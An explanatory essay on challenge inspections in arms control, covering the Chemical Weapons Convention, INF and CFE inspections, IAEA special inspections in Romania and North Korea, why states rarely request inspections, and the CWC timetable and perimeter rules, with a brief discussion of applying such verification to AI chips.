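# Challenge inspections in arms control: short-notice access, the US-Russian record, and what it implies for verifying AI compute

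## What a challenge inspection is, and how it differs from other inspections

A challenge inspection is an on-site inspection that one state demands on the territory of another because it suspects a treaty violation there. The site can be one that the other state has already declared to inspectors or one it has never disclosed. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention contains the fullest version of this right. Any member (the requesting state) can ask the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, to send a team to a suspect site in another member (the inspected state).

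A challenge inspection involves an accusation. *The CWC challenge inspection scheme*, a law-journal article, notes that a request "insinuates suspicion", since it starts from doubts about compliance. The inspected state cannot lawfully refuse, although some exceptions may narrow what the team can see.

Most arms inspections involve no accusation of cheating, including those under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011. Teams from each country visited the other's nuclear bases at short notice. They needed no suspicion to do so, and they could visit only sites that the other side had declared, a fixed number of times a year, so these were not challenge inspections. Their record is good evidence about short-notice access to very secret places, but hardly any evidence about what happens when one government accuses another of cheating.

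### Declarations, satellites and the need for inspectors

Inspectors usually start from a declaration, a state's formal statement of what it holds and where. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* why even a false declaration is useful. Suppose Russia reported only the total number of its intercontinental missiles. To catch a false total, the United States would need to know about a large share of Russia's missile bases. But if Russia has to give a figure for every base, inspectors can expose a false declaration by visiting a single base.

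States also monitor each other from a distance with their own satellites, radars and other sensors, which treaties call national technical means. The phrase entered treaty language with the US-Soviet arms talks of around 1970, when American officials worried that open talk of satellite photography would disturb Moscow. Later treaties protected this monitoring. The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (Arms Control Association, 1987) forbade each side to interfere with the other's national technical means or to hide things from them. For up to three years, it also let each side ask the other, six times a year, to display the missiles at a base for long-range mobile missiles. The host had six hours to open the shelter roofs and move the missiles and their launchers into the open, and had to leave them there until twelve hours after the request.

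Analysts can count silos, submarines and bombers in satellite images, but they cannot see how many warheads a missile carries under its nose cone. Verifying a limit on warheads therefore requires inspectors on site. Baker adds a political reason for inspections. Satellite images can be ambiguous and documents from an intelligence agency might be fake, so other governments have more reason to believe inspectors who have been to the site.

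### Routine, quota and challenge inspections

A routine inspection is a regular visit by an international body to a declared site under agreed rules. The standard example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting material from their civilian nuclear programs. Its inspectors use scales, radiation detectors, seals and cameras to compare a state's declared uranium and plutonium with what they find. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. The weakness of such a system is that it covers only what a state declares. Baker recounts that the IAEA's older arrangements repeatedly failed to detect secret facilities, and that Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections.

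A quota inspection is a short-notice visit to a declared site. Each side may make a fixed number of these visits a year without giving a reason. The INF Treaty used quota inspections, and New START later did too. Under the INF Treaty, each side could make 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. The sites were the missile bases and support facilities listed in the treaty, including closed ones. Under the inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the visiting side announced its arrival first and named the site later, so base commanders did not know in advance which site would be inspected.

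A challenge inspection is not restricted by a list of declared sites or a quota. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes it as a "safety net" beside the convention's routine visits. It lets inspectors go to plants that a state has not declared, whereas routine visits check the declared ones.

The negotiators of the chemical treaty considered combining the two by giving every state a yearly quota of challenge inspections. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), which the chairman of the talks wrote, some delegations wanted quotas to protect states and the inspectorate from too many requests. Others objected that a quota would turn an exceptional instrument into a normal one, and the draft left quotas out. The objection makes sense, because a host has no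 cause to take offence when a government uses one of its ten yearly visits, as everyone expects it to, whereas a demand for a challenge inspection singles the host out.

Use of the term "challenge inspection" varies in the literature. Baker also applies it to IAEA visits to undeclared places, which the agency calls "complementary access". Like challenge inspections, these visits can reach nearly any location in a country. But IAEA inspectors investigate on their own initiative, often after a confidential tip from an intelligence service, so no government has to openly accuse another.

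### From Soviet refusal to the factory gate

For the first decades of the Cold War, the Soviet Union refused to allow foreign inspectors on its soil and treated proposals for them as a cover for espionage. The two superpowers therefore built their treaties of the 1970s around what they could see from outside. Until 1984, monitoring of US-Soviet agreements relied on these "national technical means" alone. Smithson's *Still Rudderless*, an essay on the chemical treaty's first two years, makes this claim about arms control in general, which is too strong because the IAEA was already inspecting in states without nuclear weapons.

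In April 1984 Vice-President George Bush went to Geneva with an American draft of a chemical weapons treaty. Its central provision was the challenge inspection in its strictest form, at any time and in any place, with no right of refusal. Smithson writes that the proposal shocked other governments, which is understandable because Washington and Moscow had not yet exchanged even one routine inspection. The Soviet delegation rejected the draft that summer. NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets dash U.S. chemical ban hopes* reports that the chief Soviet negotiator, Viktor Issraelyan, called it a setback, "especially on verification". The Soviet refusal meant that the United States did not have to test whether it could accept such inspections itself.

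Moscow's position changed under Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and wanted to limit military competition with the United States. *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, an encyclopedia entry, attributes the Soviet concessions to that aim. The Soviet side accepted intrusive on-site verification in principle around the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, according to *Intermediate range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021), a history of the negotiations. The INF Treaty followed in December 1987. It abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers and was the first US-Soviet treaty with inspectors on the ground.

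An unusual provision of the INF Treaty stationed foreign inspectors at a factory gate for years. The Soviet Union planned to keep building the SS-25, a long-range missile the treaty allowed, at a plant in Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals. The plant had also assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned. The two missiles' first stages looked alike, and both missiles left the plant in similar canisters on similar rail cars. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* gives the main differences: the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages differed in length by 20 centimeters (2.87 versus 3.07 meters). Satellites could not detect that difference in length inside a closed canister.

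So the treaty gave the United States the right to station up to 30 inspectors beside the plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant. They could weigh, measure and X-ray any rail car big enough to hold a banned missile, and eight times a year they could choose a canister and have it opened. Smithson notes that the X-ray machine imaged only two thin slices of each canister, enough to rule out an SS-20 first stage.

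Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until 1987. The United States had no comparable production to monitor and offered Magna for reciprocity. The right to monitor a private company's plant was "extraordinary", according to the official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The general in charge of the American side thanked Hercules for its cooperation "after a difficult start".

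Inspection rights under the INF Treaty expired in 2001, but the treaty remained in force until August 2, 2019, when it lapsed after the United States withdrew, citing Russian noncompliance (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019). The dispute was over a Russian cruise missile. The United States no longer had the right to send inspectors, and reviving the old inspection quota would have helped only if the evidence happened to be at a listed site.

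### How "anywhere, anytime" softened

The change in Moscow also affected the chemical weapons talks. By late 1987 the Soviet Union had accepted all the major verification provisions of the 1984 American draft, according to a Federation of American Scientists newsletter, though many details remained open. The United States now had to consider the prospect of inspectors at its own secret sites.

On July 15, 1991, the United States retreated from its earlier position and submitted a paper with Australia, Britain and Japan. Under their proposal, the inspected state would get much longer warning and would negotiate the boundary of the site with the inspectors, but would have the final say. The chronology in CBW Events' *July 2021 selections* (2021) collects the press reports on the motive. Unnamed Pentagon sources said they feared that a vapor sample from a chemical inspection might reveal how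 manufacturers treated the radar-evading material used in Stealth aircraft. This account is second-hand and anonymous, but it fits what a diplomat in Geneva told reporters, which was that senators wanted assurances for the secret programs they were funding.

Critics attacked the proposal harshly. Martin Lancaster, a congressman who observed the talks, guessed that it would cut the treaty's verifiability to 10 or 15 percent. Britain had co-sponsored the paper, but ten days later a minister told Parliament that intrusive challenge inspections remained essential (Hansard 1991). France offered amendments to strengthen the text, and CBW Events reports that the Soviet Union was among their supporters, which meant the two superpowers had nearly swapped the positions they held seven years earlier.

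The chairman's note of June 1992 shows that governments were still far apart. Some delegations would give the inspected state only a few hours to prepare, others 72 or 144 hours, and one suggestion was six months. Positions on access ranged from nearly unrestricted entry to, in exceptional cases, only a flight over the site. The compromise kept most of "anywhere" by letting inspectors go to undeclared places, but it gave up much of "anytime" by allowing the inspected state more time. It also gave that state a say in drawing the perimeter, and it provided for managed access, meaning rules that let the state hide secrets unrelated to the treaty while still showing that it complies.

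### Who inspects whom

Under the INF Treaty and New START, the two parties inspected each other. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the IAEA use international civil servants. Andersson Sundén and colleagues checked how general this split is, using an Uppsala University database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other in 95% of cases. Institutional inspectors carry out inspections in 47.4% of cases in multilateral treaties, compared with 4.9% in bilateral ones. They attribute this partly to numbers, since mutual visits are manageable between two states but not among a hundred, and partly to politics, since a neutral body's finding is harder to dismiss as a hostile act.

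These shares count mechanisms on paper and may not match how often inspections took place. The bilateral treaties the post names are all between Washington and Moscow, so the 95% may reflect that relationship more than a general pattern in arms control. Still, a sensible starting guess from these figures is that a deal between two powers would probably use their own inspectors, while a wider treaty would more likely need an inspectorate.

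### Why AI chips are a candidate for inspection

Some researchers want to apply these methods to artificial intelligence. Most of their proposals concern AI compute, meaning the specialized chips on which developers train and run AI models, and the data centers that house them. Their reasoning resembles that of the IAEA, whose inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because obtaining them is the hardest step in making a bomb, and because both are rare and radioactive and so fairly easy to track. Counting AI models is impractical because a model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Training a large one, however, takes thousands of specialized chips, which are physical objects that a state can declare and an inspector can find. Baker's 2023 study was limited to this kind of industrial-scale training because verification looked relatively tractable there. The parallel with plutonium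 is loose, partly because chips give off no radiation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also point out that the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so an inspector who has found the chips still does not know whether anyone has broken a rule.

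## Who can demand an inspection, who can stop it, and why the right is rarely used

Four arms control systems let inspectors visit a suspect site outside the routine schedule, but they differ on who may start such an inspection and who may stop it. Nobody has yet applied the rules of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force because several states that must ratify it first have not done so.

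| System | Who can ask | Who decides | Can the host refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Any member state | The inspection goes ahead unless 31 of 41 Executive Council members vote against it within 12 hours | No |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996, not in force) | Any member state | The inspection goes ahead only if 30 of 51 Executive Council members vote for it within 96 hours | No |
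| IAEA safeguards agreements | The IAEA itself | The IAEA consults the state; if they disagree, its Board of Governors can demand access | Not once the Board has demanded access |
| Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe (1990) | Any member state, within a quota | No vote | Yes, but it must then give assurances about the area |

### Thirty-one votes to stop a chemical weapons inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a state requests a challenge inspection from the Executive Council, which has 41 member states, and at the same time from the Director-General, who heads the inspectorate. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and starts preparing while the Council considers it. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside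 the convention's scope. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) gives this limit as 24 hours in an annex, but the treaty text has 12.

Stopping the inspection takes a vote against it by three-quarters of all the Council's members, or 31 of 41. Since the rule counts all members and not only those who vote, a state that abstains or stays away helps the requesting state. The requesting and inspected states may not take part. If both sit on the Council, 39 members remain, but on the plain wording stopping the inspection still takes 31 votes, so it goes ahead if nine of those members abstain or stay away.

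Masahiko Asada, an international lawyer at Kyoto University, concludes in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, edited by Thakur and Haru (2006), that under the rule an inspection would follow a request almost automatically.

A vote in July 2020 illustrates how hard it is to block an inspection. The Council adopted a decision against Syria over its possession and use of chemical weapons by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020). Blocking an inspection takes 31 votes, which is more than the 29 cast for this decision and far more than the 12 states that opposed it or abstained.

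Greengarden, a law student, makes a similar count for 2018 in the article *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. He lists 12 Council members that had condemned Syria's chemical attacks and supported American-led air strikes, and says that 11 would be enough to prevent an American request from being blocked. His list includes the United States, which could not have voted on its own request. His conclusion still holds, because 11 states remain on the list and only ten of the 40 voting members are needed to keep the votes to block below 31. Greengarden also recommends that several states make the request together, to spread the blame. If every one of them counts as a requesting state, a joint request would also be harder to block, though he does not mention this, because each requesting state on the Council leaves one fewer potential vote against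 the inspection while the number needed to block it stays at 31.

Only a member state can start the process. The OPCW's Director-General confirmed in his October statement to the Council that the inspectorate cannot open an investigation on its own initiative, however credible the allegation (OPCW, 2025).

Members disagree about whether a suspicious government must seek clarification before it demands an inspection. Under Article IX, a state can ask another for clarification, directly or through the Council, and the other has ten days to answer. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a government must exhaust such consultations first. The European Union replies that the negotiators considered a text under which states "shall" first make every effort to clarify, and softened it to "should, whenever possible". Asada thinks the European reading is legally correct. The same paragraph of Article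 IX also opens by preserving each member's right to request an inspection, which is hard to reconcile with a compulsory waiting period.

National law can still block an inspection. The 1998 American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The convention has no such exception, so a president who used this power would put the United States in breach, as Asada points out. A country outside the convention can also refuse to let inspectors visit a member's military base on its territory. The member must take "all necessary measures" to get the inspectors in, but it does not break the treaty if the host country still refuses. With 193 states in the convention, few such host countries are left.

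### Thirty votes to start a nuclear test inspection

Under the test-ban treaty, the requesting state must win at least 30 of the council's 51 votes, so 22 members can block an inspection by abstaining. An evenly split vote would also block it, whereas the same split in the chemical weapons council would let an inspection go ahead.

How much this matters depends on the case. In July 2020, 71 percent of the chemical weapons Council voted against Syria, more than the 59 percent (30 of 51 votes) needed to approve an inspection under the other rule. A request with that much support would succeed under either rule. The choice of rule would decide the outcome if the state to be inspected had many friends, or if most governments preferred not to take sides.

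The test-ban treaty makes it easier for the requesting state to present evidence. A request may rest on national technical means, on readings from the treaty's worldwide network of seismic and other sensors, or on both. Every member can consult the network's readings, so a government that suspects a secret explosion could point to a recorded tremor without revealing its own intelligence. Chemical weapons production leaves no comparable signal.

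### The IAEA in Romania and North Korea

Under the IAEA's safeguards agreements, the agency itself demands the inspection, so it is not strictly a challenge inspection. If the agency considers the information from the state and from routine inspections insufficient for it to do its job, it may ask for a "special inspection" at additional locations. The state must consult the agency at once. If they cannot agree, the 35-state Board of Governors can declare access essential and urgent and call on the state to provide it.

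In 1992 the Romanian government that had replaced Nicolae Ceaușescu's dictatorship asked the agency for such an inspection of its own country. Inspectors established that the old regime had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985, whereas a bomb takes kilograms. The Board reported the breach to the UN Security Council for information only. Romania's new leaders had little to lose from the disclosure, since the blame fell on the people they had overthrown.

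In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but the International Atomic Energy Agency's analysis of samples pointed to several operations and therefore to undeclared plutonium. On February 9, 1993, the agency's Director General, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection of two sites at Yongbyon suspected of holding nuclear waste that could have settled the question. North Korea refused, calling them military sites. The agency's Board of Governors backed Blix on February 25 and gave North Korea a month to comply. On March 12 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which it had accepted inspections.

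The Board then found North Korea in breach and referred the case to the Security Council. In May the Council called on North Korea to comply, with China and Pakistan abstaining, but imposed no sanctions. In June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. The two countries signed a deal in October 1994 that froze the plutonium program and put off the question of the two sites for years. The deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and the special inspection never took place.

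The demand did not get inspectors into the sites. But the refusal turned a technical dispute over grams of plutonium into a formal finding of a breach, and the pressure that followed helped bring about the freeze. The demand also brought North Korea close to leaving the treaty. A government considering such a demand elsewhere has to weigh both effects, along with the fact that the agency had the same legal right in Romania and needed no pressure there.

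### Refusal and quotas in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe, which NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. Most of its inspections went to declared sites. A member could also ask for a challenge inspection in a "specified area" elsewhere, no larger than 65 square kilometers and no more than 16 kilometers across. Each state had to accept only a limited number of these. It could also refuse, but then had to give all reasonable assurance that the area contained no weapons limited by the treaty.

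This inspection provision was milder than the chemical convention's. Hosts had a right to refuse, so a refusal was weaker evidence of cheating than under the chemical convention, where keeping inspectors out is itself a violation. The quota also protected hosts from harassment. Russia left the treaty in 2023, and the NATO members then suspended it.

Under a related set of European agreements on advance notice of military activities, inspections began as accusations and became ordinary visits. The Stockholm document of 1986 let a state request an inspection if it doubted another's compliance, and the state had to give its reasons. The Vienna document of 1994 dropped both conditions. Asada thinks this was probably because states had come to request these inspections routinely.

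### Accusations without inspections

In 1992 some people expected at least three or four challenge inspections a year in the early life of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as Robert Mathews, an Australian defense scientist, recalls in a chapter of Thakur and Haru's book. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no member had ever requested one as of July 2025, 28 years after the convention entered into force. Nor had any member used the convention's separate procedure for investigating an alleged chemical attack.

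Governments have often suspected violations. In 2000 the United States publicly accused Iran of holding several thousand tons of chemical agent. It repeated the charge at the convention's first review conference in 2003, where it said it believed Iran had stocks of blister, blood and choking agents, and also named Sudan. Iran denied the accusation and accused the United States of violations in return. The United States did not ask for an inspection.

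Tucker reports that Cuba accused the United States of violating the convention at the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay and did not request an inspection either, although it could have. The United States has "complete jurisdiction and control" over the base under its agreement with Cuba, so it would have been the inspected state. Cuba, which keeps ultimate sovereignty, would have been both the accuser and the host country, with a duty to help the inspectors reach the base. Asada remarks that Cuba would have been more than happy to help.

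The Syrian case is more serious because people were dying. Syria joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. It gave up its declared stockpile, but reports of attacks with toxic chemicals resumed in 2014. On April 7, 2018, a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on a residential building in Douma and killed about 43 people, by Greengarden's account. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons program. Greengarden asks why governments that knew enough to target these sites did not send inspectors to them.

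Since the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024, inspectors have visited undeclared sites in Syria by agreement. OPCW (2026) describes a visit in January 2026 to a military base holding undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons. The Syrian authorities gave the team the information it needed to travel safely. As in the Romanian case, a new government helped inspectors uncover what its predecessor had hidden.

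### Why governments have not asked

Officials and scholars have offered several explanations. They fit some of these cases much better than others.

One reason states rarely request challenge inspections is that a request could expose their intelligence sources. The requesting state has to supply "all appropriate information" behind its concern, and the suspected state may be able to work out from it who talked or which telephone line was tapped. In the fictional case used in Tucker's workshop, the American evidence consists of a conversation between a pediatrician and a worker at the suspect plant, an intercepted call between two managers, and infrared images of activity at night. The organizers' sample request leaves out this evidence and gives only the site and the suspected violations. A government can therefore request an inspection without describing its sources, but it may then persuade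 fewer people, and the choice of site alone can still hint at how it learned of the activity.

Tucker suggested that this worry held the United States back over Iran, which is plausible but unproven. It did not prevent action over North Korea. In February 1993 American officials let the IAEA show its Board satellite photographs of the suspect sites, because they cared more about the outcome than about hiding what their satellites could see. The explanation is weaker still for Syria in 2018, because the three governments revealed which buildings they suspected when they bombed three sites.

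Greengarden argues that they did not need secret evidence anyway, since Syrians had posted thousands of videos of chemical attacks. The videos could support the claim that Syria was using chemical weapons, but they could not show what was inside a particular research center.

Governments may also fear that inspectors will find nothing. Asada notes that the public could take this as proof of innocence, which would make it harder for the accuser to act alone. The United States seems to have had this in mind during the negotiations, when it strongly opposed letting the convention's governing bodies rule on whether a violation had occurred. The final text requires the Council only to "address" the question. Trapp adds that governments feared a failed first attempt could damage the procedure itself.

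An inspection that found no violation did not stop the United States and its allies from attacking Barzah, a research center near Damascus. The Council had ordered inspections there twice a year. In November 2017 a team found no chemicals on the convention's control lists in its samples and saw nothing inconsistent with the convention. Five months later the United States and its allies hit Barzah with 76 missiles. Critics such as Greengarden could then quote the inspectors' report against the strike, but he also gives a reason to doubt that report. Syria learned of the first Barzah inspection in January 2017 and had it postponed, so it had more than five weeks to remove evidence, compared with about five days at most under the challenge procedure.

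Retaliation is another worry, and Iran's reply in 2003 lends it some support. A country that has just been inspected could demand an inspection in the United States, perhaps at a sensitive military laboratory. The president would then have to admit the inspectors or use the 1998 law to refuse them, which would break the convention. Greengarden expects the Council to reject a Syrian request made in revenge, but the voting rule makes that less certain than he suggests. Blocking a request takes 31 votes whether the target is a violator or an innocent state, and the United States, as the inspected state, could not vote. In 2020 only 29 members voted against Syria, even though the evidence was strong.

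Fear of retaliation seems a poor explanation in Cuba's case, unless its government had something to hide at home. More likely, Cuba expected little from an inspection, or the accusation had served its purpose once it was public. The published accounts do not settle the matter.

Russia protected Syria with soldiers on the ground and a Security Council veto over any penalty, but it had no veto over a challenge inspection. To block one, it would have needed 30 other states to join it, and the vote of July 2020 suggests that it could have counted on very few. Russia's support mattered more after an investigation. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint team with the OPCW to establish who was behind the attacks. After the team blamed Syrian forces for some of them, Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate. An accuser could therefore expect to get its inspection approved and still see no penalty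 follow. It could also expect Syria to keep the team out illegally, a risk that Greengarden takes seriously. North Korea had already shown that a determined government can do this.

The best-documented explanation for why governments did not demand a challenge inspection in Syria is that they had easier options. In 2014 the OPCW's Director-General, after consulting the main governments, set up a Fact-Finding Mission to investigate reported attacks and a second team to clear up gaps in Syria's declaration. Syria agreed to both. Trapp, who worked at the OPCW for 13 years, writes that members were reluctant to invoke the formal procedures because they seemed too politically risky.

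The drawback was that the members had not negotiated the teams' mandates, so the teams depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, and both countries could accuse them of bias. The Fact-Finding Mission also had no authority to say who was responsible for an attack. In June 2018, 82 states voted at a special conference of the members to give the OPCW that task. Its new Investigation and Identification Team reported in 2020 that there were reasonable grounds to hold Syrian government forces responsible for attacks in March 2017, and this led to the Council's decision against Syria that July. The members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, without having used a challenge inspection at any stage.

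But the alternatives cannot explain the whole record, because the special teams did not exist when the United States accused Iran or when Cuba accused the United States. Governments could still use the convention's procedure for asking questions then, and Mathews reports that several did.

The Syrian case also suggests that challenge inspections are rare more because governments are reluctant to request them than because of the treaty's rules. In September 2013 the Council gave members the right to have inspectors visit any site in Syria that a member identified as part of the chemical weapons program. The Director-General could turn down an unwarranted request, but the Council had no power to stop an inspection. This right was stronger than the one in Article IX and applied to the one country that most governments suspected, yet according to Trapp no member had used it by 2019.

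An accuser may not know where to send the inspectors. In March 2018 somebody tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury with a nerve agent of a type that Soviet scientists had developed. Britain blamed Russia, opened a criminal investigation and asked the OPCW to confirm the identity of the poison. Britain also hinted at an undeclared part of Russia's chemical weapons program but, Trapp writes, never formally pursued this as a breach of the convention. A challenge request has to name a site, and nobody can work out which Russian building to inspect from a nerve agent found in an English city. Britain has since used a procedure that does not require a named site. In March 2026 the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* called on Russia to answer questions put to it under Article IX.

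### Whether an unused right can deter

Defenders of challenge inspections reply that they may deter violations even if no one uses them. If inspectors can turn up at any building, hiding a weapons program becomes riskier and more expensive, and some governments may decide against having one. Asada sees deterrence as the main purpose of the system. In 2002 John Bolton, then the senior American official for arms control, also described challenge inspections as a deterrent, although his government had not used them against Iran.

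The absence of violations does not prove that the threat of inspection prevented them, since most states do not want chemical weapons. Better evidence would be government minutes or testimony showing that officials dropped a project, kept it small or moved it because they feared a challenge inspection. Such evidence tends to emerge when a regime falls, as in Romania. If records of Assad's program survive, they could be the best test available, because the program continued for years after Syria joined the convention.

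The public evidence so far on whether the right changes governments' behavior is discouraging. Syria used chemical weapons repeatedly while any other treaty member could have demanded an inspection. American officials believed in 2018 that Syria had scattered chemicals far beyond the three sites the United States bombed, including in schools and apartment buildings. Fear of inspectors would explain this dispersal, but so would fear of air strikes. Syria is also an unusually hard case because it joined under duress during a civil war. The right may have had more effect on governments with less at stake, but that effect would have left less evidence.

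Researchers could also compare the chemical convention with the treaty banning biological weapons, which has no inspections. If governments suspected as many members of cheating under both treaties, the inspections would appear to add little. But the chemical convention has routine inspections as well as challenge inspections, and the weapons differ, so researchers would find it hard to isolate the effect of the challenge right.

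Britain has argued that challenge inspections deter violations only if they are used, so members should request them fairly often wherever they have serious doubts. India objected that nobody should treat entering another's house as a "casual, routine, repetitive activity". If no state ever requests an inspection, potential violators learn that the risk is small, and the first request becomes a bigger event each year. But frequent requests would burden states that have done nothing wrong, and hostile governments could abuse them.

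There have been several proposals to make requesting an inspection less confrontational. In 1989 Britain proposed an "ad hoc" inspection that a state could request without alleging a breach, but developing countries thought this too similar to a challenge inspection and did not want more visits to their factories. South Africa suggested something similar in 2000. Asada proposes that a government request an inspection of a friendly state to settle a technical question, so that the first one happens without a quarrel. This would accustom members to the procedure but reveal little about how a hostile government would behave.

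Governments' preparations also show how seriously they take the prospect of an inspection. By 2002, countries including Britain, Brazil, India, Pakistan and the United States had held practice inspections, which suggests that they considered a real one possible. More recent figures suggest that many governments take the prospect less seriously. The OPCW reports that by the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not designated a point of entry, the airport or border post where an inspection team would arrive, although the convention requires them to. Members must also tell the inspectorate which radio frequencies its teams may use, and 107 had no such information on file.

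## From the demand to the gate: timetable, perimeter and managed access

The missing points of entry matter because most deadlines in a challenge inspection run from when the inspectors arrive at one. Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets these deadlines. Suppose a government suspects that a pharmaceutical plant in another country is secretly making a sarin precursor, a chemical that needs only a few more steps to become the nerve agent. The plant has 20 buildings behind a fence and also makes medicines. That country's government has never declared the plant to the OPCW.

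The United States made a real accusation of this kind in August 1998, when it destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles. It cited a soil sample that it said contained a precursor of VX, another nerve agent. Sudan had not yet joined the convention, so no one could have demanded a challenge inspection there.

The request must give the country, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the provisions the host may have broken and the reasons for suspicion. It also names an observer, whom the requesting state may send with the inspectors. The exact location can follow later, as long as the Director-General can pass it to the host at least 12 hours before the team arrives. It must include a site diagram tied to map coordinates, if possible to the nearest second (about 30 meters on the ground).

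The experts at Tucker's workshop advised the requesting state to withhold the location. All 41 Council members receive the request at once, and one of them will probably tell the host. Withholding the location helps less if the host is guilty, because it already knows which plant makes the precursor.

### The timetable

In the example, the request reaches The Hague on Monday and the Council does not stop it. The host learns the location at 8 a.m. on Tuesday, and the team lands at 8 p.m. The table gives the latest time the convention allows for each step at an undeclared site.

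| Latest time | Step | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours before landing | The host learns which site the team will inspect | Tuesday, 8 a.m. |
| Landing | The team arrives at the point of entry and presents its mandate | Tuesday, 8 p.m. |
| 12 hours after landing | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | Wednesday, 8 a.m. |
| 24 hours | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | Wednesday, 8 p.m. |
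| 36 hours | The team reaches the perimeter and starts monitoring the exits itself | Thursday, 8 a.m. |
| 108 hours | Any dispute over the perimeter ends, and the inspectors go in | Sunday, 8 a.m. |
| 192 hours | The inspection ends after 84 hours, unless the host agrees to extend it | Wednesday, 8 p.m. |
| 72 hours after the team's return to its office | Preliminary report | The following week |
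| 20 days after the inspection | Draft final report goes to the host | |
| 30 days after the inspection | Final report | |

The host therefore has about five days between learning which plant is under suspicion and letting inspectors in, with 12 hours before they land and 108 after. The 12 hours are a minimum, so the total can be longer. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 84-hour inspection period starts when the inspectors get access to the site and runs continuously, excluding briefings before and after their work.

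If the host had declared the plant, it would have to bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours of landing, and the briefing and discussion of the inspection plan could take no more than three hours. The inspectors would be inside the plant within 27 hours of landing instead of 108. The slowest timetable therefore applies to undeclared sites, where a government would be most likely to hide a weapons program. Hosts get more time at these sites because the operators, unlike those of declared plants, do not expect inspectors. Tucker notes that the government may first have to find out who owns the place, obtain a usable map and secure information that has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

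### Settling the perimeter

The requesting state proposes the first boundary, called the requested perimeter. It must run at least 10 meters outside any building and any existing security fence it encloses, and it may not cut through such a fence. If the proposed perimeter breaks these rules, the inspection team redraws it.

A host that dislikes the requested perimeter can propose an alternative, but the alternative must contain the whole of the requested area and should stay close to the requested perimeter. The host should normally meet at least two of three tests: the alternative does not enclose a significantly larger area, it runs at a short and uniform distance from the requested perimeter, and at least part of the requested perimeter is visible from it.

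Tucker gives two reasons a host might want to open more ground to inspection. A wider perimeter keeps the inspectors farther from sensitive buildings while they wait outside, and it gives a cheating host more places to hide things it has moved. In the example, the inspectors may take soil and air samples in a band up to 50 meters wide outside the perimeter. If the host moves the line 60 meters outward, each sample comes from at least 60 meters farther from the suspect building.

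The two sides can negotiate at the point of entry for up to 24 hours after landing. If they disagree, the host must take the team to the alternative perimeter, where they can negotiate for another 72 hours. After that, the host's alternative perimeter becomes final. But the host cannot use the dispute to delay the inspection, because it must give access within the requested perimeter no later than 108 hours after landing, whether or not the two sides have agreed.

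Interpretations of the Chemical Weapons Convention differ on whether a host that agrees on the perimeter early must also admit the inspectors early. The Convention requires access "as soon as possible", and within 108 hours at most. According to Tucker, the US Department of Defense regarded the full 108 hours as an absolute right, which others disputed. In the workshop's fictional inspection, the host agreed on the perimeter 28 hours after the first inspectors landed but still kept the team outside until hour 108. The phrase "as soon as possible" weighs against such a delay, but the inspectors cannot enforce it.

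### What can leave the site

The convention relies on monitoring exits rather than on a movement freeze, which would require the host to stop moving relevant items once inspectors have named the site. Twelve hours after the inspectors land, the host must start recording all vehicles leaving the requested perimeter, using traffic logs, photographs, video or chemical detectors that the team supplies. It can also let inspectors do the recording. Once the team reaches the perimeter, it takes over the monitoring and may search departing vehicles, subject to the host's right to protect secrets.

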